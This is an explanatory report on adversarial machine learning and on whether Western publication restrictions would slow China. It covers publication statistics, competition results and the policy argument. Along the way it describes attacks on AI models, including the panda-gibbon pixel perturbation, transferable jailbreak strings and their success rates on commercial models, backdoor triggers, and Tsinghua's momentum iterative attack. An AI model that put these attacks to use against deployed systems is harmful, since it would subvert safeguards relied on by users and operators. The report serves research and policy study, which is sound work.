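# China's adversarial machine learning research and whether restricting Western publication would work

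## What is adversarial machine learning, and why would a government restrict it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, which gives them weaknesses that ordinary software doesn't have. An attacker can give a model an input designed to mislead it, or tamper with the data it learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to a theoretical paper from 1988 and work on spam filters in 2004. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the kind of model used in most of today's AI.

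Researchers publish most of what they find, including attacks, and people in China can read these papers as easily as Americans can. Some people therefore ask whether Western governments should restrict publication. Others reply that restrictions would achieve little, because Chinese universities and firms already publish more of this research than those of any other country.

### A panda and a gibbon

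An image classifier is a model that sorts pictures into categories. It can correctly label a photograph of a panda, then label the same photograph "gibbon" after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) still use it.

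The attacker calculates the changes by adapting the method used to train the model. In training, a model's makers measure how wrong its answers are and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to make it less wrong. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and calculates which way to adjust each pixel to make the model more wrong. Each adjustment is tiny, but they all push the model towards the same mistake, and their effects add up across the image. In one of Goodfellow's tests, a network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

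The altered panda is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has changed on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake. If *f* is the model, *x* the original image and *x′* the altered one, the attacker wants *f(x′) ≠ f(x)* while keeping ‖*x′ − x*‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. Someone attacking with a physical object can make larger changes, as long as they don't look suspicious. Vassilev and colleagues describe stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else.

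*Robustness* is how reliably a model behaves correctly when it is attacked or given unusual input. The known methods of making an image classifier more robust tend to make it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears in response to a particular trigger, such as a small white square in an image. The model otherwise works normally, so its owner has little reason to suspect anything.

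A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker does not need to make the input look normal to people, because only the model processes it.

Researchers score all of these by *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim. The figure is easy to misread because it depends on how successes are counted and how often the requests succeed without an attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues had a computer search for strings of text that would each jailbreak many requests. Against GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, a single string succeeded on 47.4 percent of 388 test requests. The rate rose to 86.6 percent when they counted a success if any one of several strings worked. In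 *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image-based attack scored 26 percent on GPT-5, but the same requests scored 24 percent with no attack.

### Attacking a model one cannot see

The panda attack needs the model's parameters, so it is a *white-box* attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's internals. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. If only white-box attacks worked, an army could protect its target-recognition software by keeping the parameters secret.

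Keeping a model secret gives it much less protection than it would otherwise because of *transferability*, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. An attacker can train their own model on similar data or download an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are public. They use their full access to that model to develop an attack, then try it on the target, which they have never inspected. This can succeed because models trained for the same task tend to draw the boundaries between categories in similar places.

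Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100 percent of adversarial examples transfer from one image classifier to another, depending on the two models and the data. They add that an attack that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another.

Attacks on language models also transfer unevenly. Zou and colleagues built jailbreaks on small open models that worked 46.9 percent of the time on GPT-4 but only 2.1 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. They suspected that similarity between models explained part of the gap, because one of their open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

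The results from 2026 are also mixed. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports transfer rates of 64.0 percent on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The image-based attack that barely affected GPT-5 lowered the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 30 percent to 20. In *JailBound* (2026), a study from November, transferred jailbreaks did worst against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with Gemini in between. Transfer from a small model therefore seems to remain a real threat to many commercial systems but a weak one to the best defended. All three attacks started from versions of Qwen, the open-weight family that the Chinese firm Alibaba releases, so a Chinese attacker needs no Western model to begin.

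Defences against jailbreaks have improved, though unevenly. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of attacking four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of requests, for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak, and costs across the four models varied more than a hundredfold. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

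### The security worry

Governments worry because their agencies, and the firms they depend on, now use models that somebody could subvert. *Counter-AI* means military or intelligence action to deceive, degrade or subvert an opponent's AI systems. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official who led the agency's digital transformation describes some possible attacks. In one scenario, a reconnaissance drone mistakes enemy vehicles for civilian infrastructure because the enemy has put a certain pattern on them. In another, a system that sifts intelligence misses important information because someone has manipulated it. Commercial systems are exposed too. In a third scenario, an insider falsifies a bank's lending data, and the bank's model then rejects good applicants.

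These cases are hypothetical, but China's military trains its troops for "counter-AI warfare", Defense One (2025) reported. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) explicitly links the threat to open research. It discusses attacks from the academic literature, including backdoors and inputs that exhaust a system's computing resources, alongside the record of Russian and Chinese state hackers.

Publication adds to this danger only if a rival learns something usable from the papers, and there is reason to doubt how often that happens. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warned that the research focused heavily on a few attack types that may not represent plausible real-world attacks. In a study with a military setting, researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, cite an earlier review that reached a similar conclusion. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers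 examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The criminals had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the mathematical methods common in journals. However, the behaviour of criminals seeking quick money is a poor guide to what a state would do with a laboratory, a budget and one high-value target.

The case for secrecy is also stronger in adversarial machine learning than in ordinary computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the vendor, gives it time to issue a repair, and then publishes. That practice depends on a repair, and in adversarial machine learning there often isn't a complete one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound on publication but were later defeated by stronger attacks. Zou and colleagues warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and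 Anthropic before publishing. They expected the companies to block the particular examples in the paper, but doubted whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness.

Individual attack methods become less effective over time. When *Attention-Guided Reward* reran the 2023 method against o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method succeeded 2.0 and 2.7 percent of the time. Newer attacks of the same kind do far better. A restriction would therefore have to stop the publication of new findings for as long as it lasted, since withholding the old ones would soon protect nothing.

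### Forms a restriction could take

Approaches to disclosure range from full publication to full secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), observe that computer security is near the open end while biosecurity, cryptography and nuclear security are more guarded, and they see no reason to assume that any one field's practices will suit AI. A government, or the researchers themselves, could choose among several intermediate measures, which prevent rather different things.

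**Classification** makes a finding an official secret. It is easiest to apply to research that a government does itself or pays for, and defence agencies fund some of this field. DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Army's research office all supported Zou and colleagues, who chose to disclose their work in full.

**Review before publication** allows research to be published unless a reviewer objects. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argued that the field should debate limits, as synthetic biology and nuclear physics already do, and proposed criteria for deciding when to withhold something. The reviewer could be a state office, a funder or a conference.

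**Export controls on technical knowledge** treat the transfer of know-how to a foreigner like the shipment of a controlled good. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that academics who work with colleagues in a rival country may already have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the US register of items under export control. They add that a state might fear that a rival could gain more than the leading state from joint work on AI safety, or could plant a backdoor in infrastructure the two sides build together.

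**Bars on conference participation** cut off conversation and peer review and keep Chinese papers away from a Western audience, but Chinese readers can still download Western papers. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, announced a rule that shut out submissions from Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and other Chinese entities under US sanctions. China's largest federation of scientists and engineers responded with a boycott, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. NeurIPS then apologised and narrowed the rule, saying that a misunderstanding with its lawyers had made it much broader than the law required.

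**Voluntary withholding** needs no law. A laboratory can publish a result without the code or data that would make it easy to misuse, or delay publication until a countermeasure is ready. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported in 2018 that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, favoured suppressing findings outright in rare cases. Scharre's test was whether a harmful finding is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. It is a good test because secrecy could protect such a finding.

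### The futility argument

If the West adopted any of these measures while China imposed none, the result would be a *unilateral restriction*. The main objection to one is that it would be futile. Set out in premises, the argument runs:

1. China already produces adversarial machine learning research comparable to the West's.
2. It would go on doing so without Western papers.
3. What a restriction would still withhold is small.
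4. Restriction has costs.

So restriction is not worthwhile.

The first premise is partly about how much China publishes, which "How much of the published research comes from China?" covers, and partly about skill, for which "How have Chinese teams done in international competitions?" has the better evidence. "Could Chinese researchers have found the same attacks without Western papers?" addresses the second premise, and "What could a Western restriction still keep from China?" addresses the third. "What happened when one side withheld findings or limited exchange?" covers the costs and tests the second premise against past cases.

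No author seems to have made the whole argument for this field, so it has to be assembled from work written for other purposes. Zou and colleagues come close to the second premise when they defend publishing their methods, which they say "would be discoverable by any dedicated team". They had no particular country in mind, and wanting to publish gave them a motive to believe this. Jürgen Wastl of the research data firm Digital Science provides evidence for the first premise, even though he warns that open collaboration can channel intellectual property to China. In Nextgov's *China's AI surge exposes America's blind spot*, he reports that China's output of AI research exceeds that of the United States, the European Union and Britain combined. His figure comes from his own firm's report and covers AI as a whole.

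An essay in Just Security comes closest to the third premise, though again for AI in general. It argues that innovation is now so spread out that export controls can no longer determine who leads. The NeurIPS affair is a small example of the drawbacks of restrictions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found that even after the apology, the Chinese federation would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assessed scientists' work, and that some Chinese researchers were unsure whether to submit.

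A defender of restriction can point to gaps in this argument. China's present output does not establish the second premise, because Chinese researchers produced it while reading Western papers freely. The third premise also does not follow from the first two. A country can match its rival across a whole field and still lack a particular finding, and one finding may be enough to defeat a particular weapon.

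The conclusion also requires the harms of restriction to outweigh any small remaining benefit, which depends on how much a delay matters. The Just Security essay itself acknowledges that controls "may buy time and complicate an adversary's path to the frontier". A year's delay could matter a good deal to an air force about to field a new recognition system, even if China eventually acquired the same knowledge. The argument concerns only *foreign availability*, meaning whether a rival can get comparable knowledge from sources outside the restricting country's control. China may have such sources where a criminal gang or a poorer state does not, so a restriction that failed against China could still keep some knowledge from them.

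## How much of the published research comes from China?

Chinese organisations contributed to about 27 percent of English-language articles on adversarial machine learning published worldwide from 2019 to 2024, and American organisations contributed to 18 percent. India came third with 12 percent and Britain fourth with 4 percent. These estimates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University.

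ETO also counts *top-cited articles*, the 10 percent most cited from each publication year. China leads there too, with 32 percent of the world total against 26 percent for the United States. The table gives ETO's figures for six countries, and its last column shows the share of each country's articles that are top-cited.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of its articles that are top-cited |
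|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 | 12% |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 854 | 14% |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 | 181 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 | 218 | 16% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 | 201 | 20% |
| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 | 139 | 22% |

### Volume and influence

If citations fell at random, about 10 percent of each country's articles would be top-cited, meaning among the most-cited tenth. Both China and the US exceed that share, the US by slightly more, so China leads in top-cited articles because it publishes more. If Chinese researchers had written only as many articles as Americans did, with the same share top-cited, they would have had about 730 top-cited articles, compared with 854 for the US.

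The gap in average citations looks much wider, at 43.3 per American article and 25.9 per Chinese one. Most of it comes from a small number of heavily cited papers. America's top-cited articles average 226.4 citations and China's 129.2, but outside that group the averages work out to about 13 and 12. Age probably matters too. Articles gather citations for years, and a typical Chinese article is newer because China's output has grown while America's has not.

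The typical American article therefore has little advantage over the typical Chinese one, but Americans still write more of the most-cited papers. Citations are a poor guide to which papers a restriction should protect, because they reflect how useful other researchers found an article, and a standard test for defences can be cited as often as a new attack.

China's 32 percent share of the top tenth may overstate its influence elsewhere, because a large national community that cites its own work can lift more of that work into the top tenth. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that runs ETO, found that highly cited Chinese publications in AI as a whole received 35 percent of their citations from outside China. American publications did better abroad. CSET's data end in 2019, though, and it found that citations of Chinese work from abroad had risen steadily.

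ETO's figures also give a rough upper limit on how much research a restriction could cover. If the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany all restricted publication, they would affect at most 31 percent of the world's articles and about 45 percent of the top-cited ones. The true figures for those five are lower because articles with authors in two of the countries are counted twice, but smaller Western countries would add to the total. If the US acted alone, it would affect 18 percent of all articles and 26 percent of the top-cited ones.

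### The main Chinese groups

Nine of the ten institutions that published the most articles were Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with many research institutes, came first with 545, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 384. The academy's university had 355, Zhejiang University 341 and Shanghai Jiao Tong University 285. The only exception was Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with 282.

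No American university appears partly because ETO lists the campuses of the University of California separately. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, treats them as one institution and ranked it first in the world for adversarial AI in 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, by contrast, benefits from having many institutes combined in its total. Its researchers often also have a post at its university, so some articles probably count for both.

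The leading Chinese universities have a much higher share of top-cited articles than the national average of 12 percent. Tsinghua had 89 top-cited articles, more than any other institution in the world and 23 percent of its output. The academy had 88, or 16 percent, and Zhejiang had 67, or 20 percent. Peking University's articles averaged 57.8 citations and Tsinghua's 57.2, both well above the American average, though any elite university looks better when compared with a whole country. Other Chinese institutions must produce many articles that few people cite.

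Tsinghua turns up most often elsewhere. A Tsinghua team won the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues described, and the university also has more top-cited articles on AI safety than any other institution. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, publishes too little to make the top ten by volume but had 48 top-cited articles, averaging 157.6 citations.

Xidian University has a more obvious security interest. It published 227 articles, 48 of them top-cited. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* ranked it level with the Chinese Academy of Sciences as the world's leading source of top-cited cybersecurity papers from 2017 to 2022. ETO described Xidian as little known in the West and noted its apparent ties to Chinese hacking groups.

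Among companies, the two countries are close to even. Microsoft published 140 articles, Tencent 128, Alibaba 125 and IBM 120. Five of the ten most prolific companies are American. The five Chinese ones include Baidu (52), Huawei (44) and the electricity utility State Grid (36). Company totals are probably the least reliable of these numbers. ETO found few big American companies near the top of its cybersecurity rankings, and suggested that companies such as Google and Microsoft may hold back security work for commercial or security reasons, or publish it on their own websites, where ETO's database may miss it. If the same is true of adversarial machine learning, some of the best American knowledge of how to attack AI models is already outside the open literature.

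### AI safety and cybersecurity

The US leads China in AI safety research as a whole. ETO counted 11,829 American articles and 6,772 Chinese ones from 2019 to 2024. Of the top-cited articles, 1,643 were American and 916 were Chinese. From 2017 to 2022, China published more cybersecurity research than the US, but the US had more of the top-cited work.

| Field | China, all articles | US, all articles | China, top-cited | US, top-cited |
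|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 27% | 18% | 32% | 26% |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 17% | 25% | 31% |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 16% | 30% |

China is unusually strong in adversarial machine learning, even compared with its work in closely related fields. Chinese organisations published more on it than on AI safety, while American organisations published nearly twice as much on AI safety as on adversarial machine learning.

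One likely reason is that the field grew out of image recognition. CSET found that China's most influential AI papers clustered in computer vision and in applications to surveillance and industry, while America's clustered in new learning algorithms and in AI ethics and safety. A laboratory that builds face recognition systems has good reason to study how people fool them, and it already has models on which to test attacks.

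The two fields overlap. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses what it describes as a very broad definition of AI safety, which includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability (whether people can tell why a model gave an answer) and value alignment (whether a system pursues the goals people want it to). An article on defending an image classifier could therefore count in both fields. America's lead in AI safety would probably be larger without such articles. The lead is shrinking, however, because China's output on AI safety rose by 365 percent over the six years and America's by 66 percent.

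### How ETO makes its counts

ETO draws on a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. It credits an article to a country if at least one author gives an address there, whatever the author's nationality, so a Chinese citizen working in Chicago adds to the American total. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website that carries the counts, gives the example of a paper with one author in Texas and one in Tokyo, which counts once for the US and once for Japan.

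Each US-Chinese paper adds one to both countries' totals, which inflates them. CSET found that these collaborations made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI publications in 2019. But they cannot explain China's lead, because removing them would lower both totals equally. China would still be ahead by 2,920 articles overall and 230 top-cited ones.

Several gaps in the data matter more:

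- **Chinese-language work.** The counts cover only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO says Chinese policies have made it hard to obtain publication data in Chinese, and it urges particular care with figures on China. This lowers the Chinese total by an unknown amount.
- **Secret work.** Military and commercial research that nobody publishes is missing for every country. A state would presumably keep its best attacks there, so the counts say little about what either country's armed forces can do.
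- **Recent work.** According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying collection, the latest two years may be materially incomplete. America's 9 percent fall could therefore partly reflect missing records. The same delay should affect Chinese articles, though, so it does not easily explain why one country's output doubled while the other's fell.

Deciding which articles belong to the field is harder than deciding where they come from. For most fields, apparently including this one, ETO's software converts relevant Wikipedia articles and every article in the collection into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores how closely each article in the collection matches the Wikipedia text. ETO considers the method reliable in the aggregate but says it sometimes misclassifies individual articles.

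ETO gives error rates for its AI safety classifier, which works differently. ETO's staff judged that about 27 percent of the articles this classifier labelled as AI safety were not, and that it missed about 20 percent of those that were. Even two people labelling the same articles independently agreed only 75 percent of the time. Errors this common make any exact total doubtful, but they would distort the comparison between countries only if the software made more mistakes with one country's articles than with the other's.

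The count might include articles from outside the field, because "adversarial" has more than one meaning. In a generative adversarial network, two models train against each other until one of them can produce realistic images or other data. This involves no attack, but the vocabulary is similar enough that software that sorts articles by similarity could easily confuse the two subjects. Even the articles that do belong to the field include defences, surveys and attacks on toy models that no army or bank would use. Certainly not every one of the 8,984 Chinese articles describes a way to break a deployed system, and the same is true of the American articles.

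Some evidence suggests that generative adversarial networks do not account for China's rise. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) compared the wording of computer science papers from 2014–2017 with that of papers from 2019–2023. The word "adversarial" became 435 percent more frequent in papers with a Chinese affiliation and 114 percent more frequent worldwide. The phrase "generative adversarial" became 217 percent more frequent in papers with a Chinese affiliation and 139 percent more frequent worldwide. Because the phrase grew more slowly than the word in the Chinese papers, other uses of the word there must have grown by more than 435 percent.

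Wagner also found that several security terms had become much rarer in Chinese papers. Use of "spoofing" fell by 89 percent, "malware" by 83 and "cryptography" by 63, all far more than worldwide. She thinks researchers may be choosing less sensitive words because foreign governments now scrutinise work with China. If she is right, a count that relies on security vocabulary will miss research that Chinese authors now describe in blander terms. Her results are preliminary, based on samples of 4,000 to 8,000 papers, and a real change in research topics could produce the same pattern. Nothing suggests that Chinese authors are avoiding the word "adversarial".

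### The Australian count

ASPI is a useful check because it uses a different database and divides the credit for each paper among the authors. Each author of a five-author paper adds 20 percent of the credit to their country's total, so a joint paper is never counted twice. Like ETO, ASPI looks at the most-cited 10 percent of papers. Its category, "Adversarial AI – reverse engineering", is broader than attacks and defences because it includes reverse engineering, which means working out how a system functions by examining it.

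ASPI's *AUKUS Relevant Technologies*, published in 2023, attributes 30.9 percent of the highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022 to China and 25.1 percent to the US. ETO's figures are similar, at 32 and 26 percent, even though the two organisations used very different methods. China's lead is therefore unlikely to be just a product of one organisation's software or counting rules.

ASPI also found that the US, Britain and Australia, the members of the AUKUS defence partnership, had a combined share of 33.7 percent, ahead of China's. Although seven of the ten leading institutions were Chinese, ASPI rated the risk of a Chinese monopoly as low because China's lead over the US was only 1.23 to 1.

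That combined lead has probably gone. ACS's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reports that by 2024 ASPI was describing the three allies as "on par with China" in adversarial AI. ASPI's 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, found that China's share of highly cited research had risen in all 74 technologies it tracks. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reports that China now leads in 69 of them. The article gives no separate share for adversarial AI, but the allies' margin in 2023 was less than three percentage points, so a modest Chinese gain at their expense would have erased it.

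ASPI treats these figures as a sign of a country's future strength in a technology, not as a measure of its present level. ETO also warns against using publication counts alone to decide who is ahead. For the futility argument, the counts are good evidence that China has a large and capable research community in this field, but that community has been able to read Western papers.

### Security conferences and jailbreaks

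The totals above include preprints, which anyone can post. The main security conferences reject most submissions, so a strong Chinese showing there would be better evidence of quality. EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022), a running tally of papers at these conferences, found that American institutions took every place in the top ten in each five-year window ending between 2000 and 2014. By 2022, half of the top ten were from other countries. In the count for 2022 alone, Tsinghua was in the top three, along with CISPA in Germany and ETH Zurich in Switzerland.

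That tally covers system security generally and is now four years old. Conferences on computer systems, a neighbouring field, suggest how much the share may have changed since. *How international are international computing conferences?* (2026) found that at USENIX ATC, a leading systems conference, the share of papers from Asia, mainly from China, rose from nearly 5 percent in 2012 to about 63 percent in 2024, while the American share fell from 78 to 27 percent. Other top systems conferences began to change only in the last four years. Security conferences have their own reviewers and habits, so systems conferences may not be a close guide to them.

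There seems to be no count of jailbreak research by country. This is a serious gap, because most of the growth in that research has come since 2023 and ETO's figures stop in 2024, so they mostly reflect years when adversarial machine learning was largely about images.

The nearest substitutes are counts of research on language models in general, and their results differ. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. The US ranked first for papers on language models in every year and China second, although Tsinghua and Zhejiang had joined the leading institutions by 2024. China is ahead in at least one specialism. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that at ICSE, a major software engineering conference, Chinese institutions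 were on 45 percent of language-model papers from 2023 to 2026 and American ones on 32 percent.

Estimates of Chinese safety research on the most advanced models are much smaller than ETO's totals. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the preceding six months, a substantial portion of them from 11 research groups. That is about 180 a year, whereas ETO, which defines AI safety broadly, counts an average of more than 1,100 a year for China. Research on jailbreaking the latest models may be similarly concentrated, in which case the abilities of a few groups matter more than the national total.

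## How have Chinese teams done in international competitions?

Chinese teams have won several international competitions in adversarial machine learning, including all three tracks of a 2017 contest run by Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. Contest results are better evidence of skill than publication counts because every team faces the same task. But teams from the United States and Canada have won other contests, often with a Tsinghua team close behind.

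The table lists the main contests with known winners. It counts a team as Chinese if its members worked or studied at a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality.

| Contest | Task | First place | Other Chinese placings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, 2017 | Attack and defend image classifiers | Tsinghua, in all three tracks | – |
| DEF CON, August 2018 | Attack rival teams' classifiers live | Tsinghua | – |
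| CAAD online contest, 2018 | Attack and defend image classifiers | Yash Sharma's team in both attack tracks; Facebook and Johns Hopkins in defence | Tsinghua second in two tracks and third in one |
| CAAD live final, October 2018 | Attack rival teams' classifiers live | Facebook and Johns Hopkins | Tsinghua third |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Attack with a limited number of test inputs, and defend | ÉTS Montreal in one track; Petuum and Carnegie Mellon in two | Tsinghua second in two tracks; Tianjin fourth in two |
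| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 (one of four tracks) | Find backdoor triggers in a small language model | Confirm Labs | – |
| CLAS, 2024 (backdoor track) | Find backdoor triggers in a code-writing model | Chinese Academy of Sciences | – |
| Singapore's Global Challenge, 2024 | Jailbreak small language models | Beihang, Anhui and Qiyuan Laboratory | Tsinghua third; Chinese Academy of Sciences and RealAI fifth |

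### The Google Brain contest

Researchers usually test their own defences against attacks they already know, so a defence may look strong only because nobody has tried the right attack. To address this, Google Brain held a contest in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences, and it ran every attack against every defence. It announced the contest in May 2017 and took final entries on 1 October.

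The competition had three tracks. In the untargeted track, an attack had to make a classifier give any wrong label. In the targeted track, it had to produce a specific wrong label the organisers had chosen, which is much harder. In the defence track, teams submitted classifiers meant to label altered images correctly. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

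The organisers used 5,000 secret images. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an attack could change each pixel by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16, depending on the batch, and had 500 seconds to process 100 images. The attackers could not see the defences or send them test images, so their success depended on transferability. An attack's score was its success rate across all the defences, and a defence's score was the share of altered images it labelled correctly across all the attacks.

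Tsinghua's team, called TSAIL after its research group, came first in every track.

| Track | TSAIL | Runner-up | Organisers' best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.346 |
| Targeted attack | 0.402 | 0.369 | 0.200 |
| Defence | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.773 |

Tsinghua's TSAIL team narrowly won the untargeted attack contest, and plenty of other entrants did nearly as well. TSAIL's attack succeeded in 410,363 of 525,000 attempts, compared with 407,849 for the runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony's mobile phone business in Sweden. Fifth place scored 0.756, and more than 40 entries beat the organisers' baseline, a standard published attack.

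The scores are averages, so an entry could score well overall and still do badly against one opponent. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated how each entry did against its most difficult opponent. TSAIL's defence scored only 0.118 by this measure, meaning that one attack made it mislabel 88 percent of the images. The best defence by this measure scored 0.536 but had finished 24th overall. TSAIL's untargeted attack fooled one defence only 13.6 percent of the time, while Huang's fooled every defence at least 34.1 percent of the time.

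For security, the worst case matters more than the average. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks on average but fails completely against one of them isn't safe to deploy. TSAIL built the best entry under the contest's scoring rule, but not necessarily the most secure classifier.

### The momentum method

TSAIL won both attack tracks with a method its members designed to improve transfer. They based it on an iterative attack that Google researchers had published.

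The attack that made a model label the panda as a gibbon changes the image in a single step. It assumes that the model's response grows in proportion to the size of the change. This assumption often fails, which makes the attack weak.

An iterative attack instead takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each. It is much stronger against the model the attacker is working on, but it also fits that model's peculiarities, so the result may not fool any other model. This is overfitting, which also happens when a model memorises its training data and then does badly on anything new.

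TSAIL added momentum, a technique that researchers already used to train neural networks. At each step the attack combines the newly calculated direction with the directions of earlier steps:

*new direction = μ × accumulated direction + current calculation*

The number μ sets how much of the previous steps carries over into the next one. If the calculation favours brightening a pixel at one step and darkening it at the next, the two largely cancel, which reduces the effect of a signal that was probably a quirk of one step. If every step favours brightening the pixel, the effect builds up. The attack therefore ends up with changes that keep working as the image is altered, and these are more likely to work on a different model. TSAIL also attacked several models at once, which makes transfer more likely.

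In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) judged the entry otherwise fairly typical. Most teams had used iterative attacks on several models, and momentum seems to account for its lead. That lead was half a percentage point, about what one would expect from adding a single good idea to a common method.

Momentum helped less in the targeted track. The TSAIL team found that its targeted attacks did not transfer at all within the time limit, so it concentrated on a few well-known models that it expected the defenders to use. Many defenders did use them, so its score of 0.402 is partly due to guessing well. Every targeted attack in the contest failed completely against at least one defence.

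The winning defence was a neural network that cleaned each image before it reached the classifier. Earlier cleaners tried to restore the original pixels, but the small errors they left behind grew as the image passed through the classifier. TSAIL instead trained its cleaner on 20,000 photographs and attacked versions of them so that the classifier's internal response to a cleaned image would match its response to the original. This worked well against attackers who did not know about the cleaner, but Sharma and colleagues report that other researchers later found it did not withstand a white-box attack.

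### Wins and losses in 2018

DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted a live contest in August 2018. Six invited teams had to alter images so that a rival's classifier would label them as a particular wrong object. They knew nothing about the classifier and could not observe how it responded to other inputs. An article on Alibaba Cloud's website reports that TSAIL won, again by using momentum and attacking several models at once. With only six teams competing, the result adds only a little to the evidence from 2017.

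TSAIL did less well in the larger contests that followed. The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) repeated the 2017 format online, with nearly a hundred teams. GeekPwn (2018), the hacking contest that hosted it, announced the results in Shanghai. Sharma's team won both attack tracks and came third in defence, which a team from Facebook and Johns Hopkins University won. TSAIL came second in targeted attack and in defence, and third in untargeted attack.

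GeekPwn also held a live final in Shanghai in October. Yuxin Wu of Facebook and Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins won it, and TSAIL came third. The winners' altered images made Amazon's commercial celebrity recognition service mistake the host for Arnold Schwarzenegger, so the skills involved did have some use outside the contest.

Google Brain had required entrants in 2017 to release their code, so anyone could build on TSAIL's attack. Sharma's team started with that attack, shortened to meet a tighter time limit, but it placed only seventh in a practice round. They then borrowed an idea from the fourth-place entry in 2017 and trained a neural network in advance to produce the altered images. In their tests, which allowed larger changes than the 2017 rules, TSAIL's old attack fooled TSAIL's old defence on 69.9 percent of images, while the new attack fooled it on all of them.

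A winning method had become ordinary within about a year, and publication had helped Western researchers overtake a Chinese team. The requirement to publish methods also gives intelligence agencies, and companies that want to keep their best methods secret, good reason not to enter. Contest results therefore mostly reflect the work of people who publish, in both China and the West.

The third contest of the year was harder for defenders. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* that attacks in 2017 had to be generic because attackers could not test anything on the target model. They consider such attacks much easier to defend against than attacks made for a specific model. Their contest let an attack send the model up to 1,000 inputs for each image and see the label it returned. Attacks scored better if they needed smaller changes to the image.

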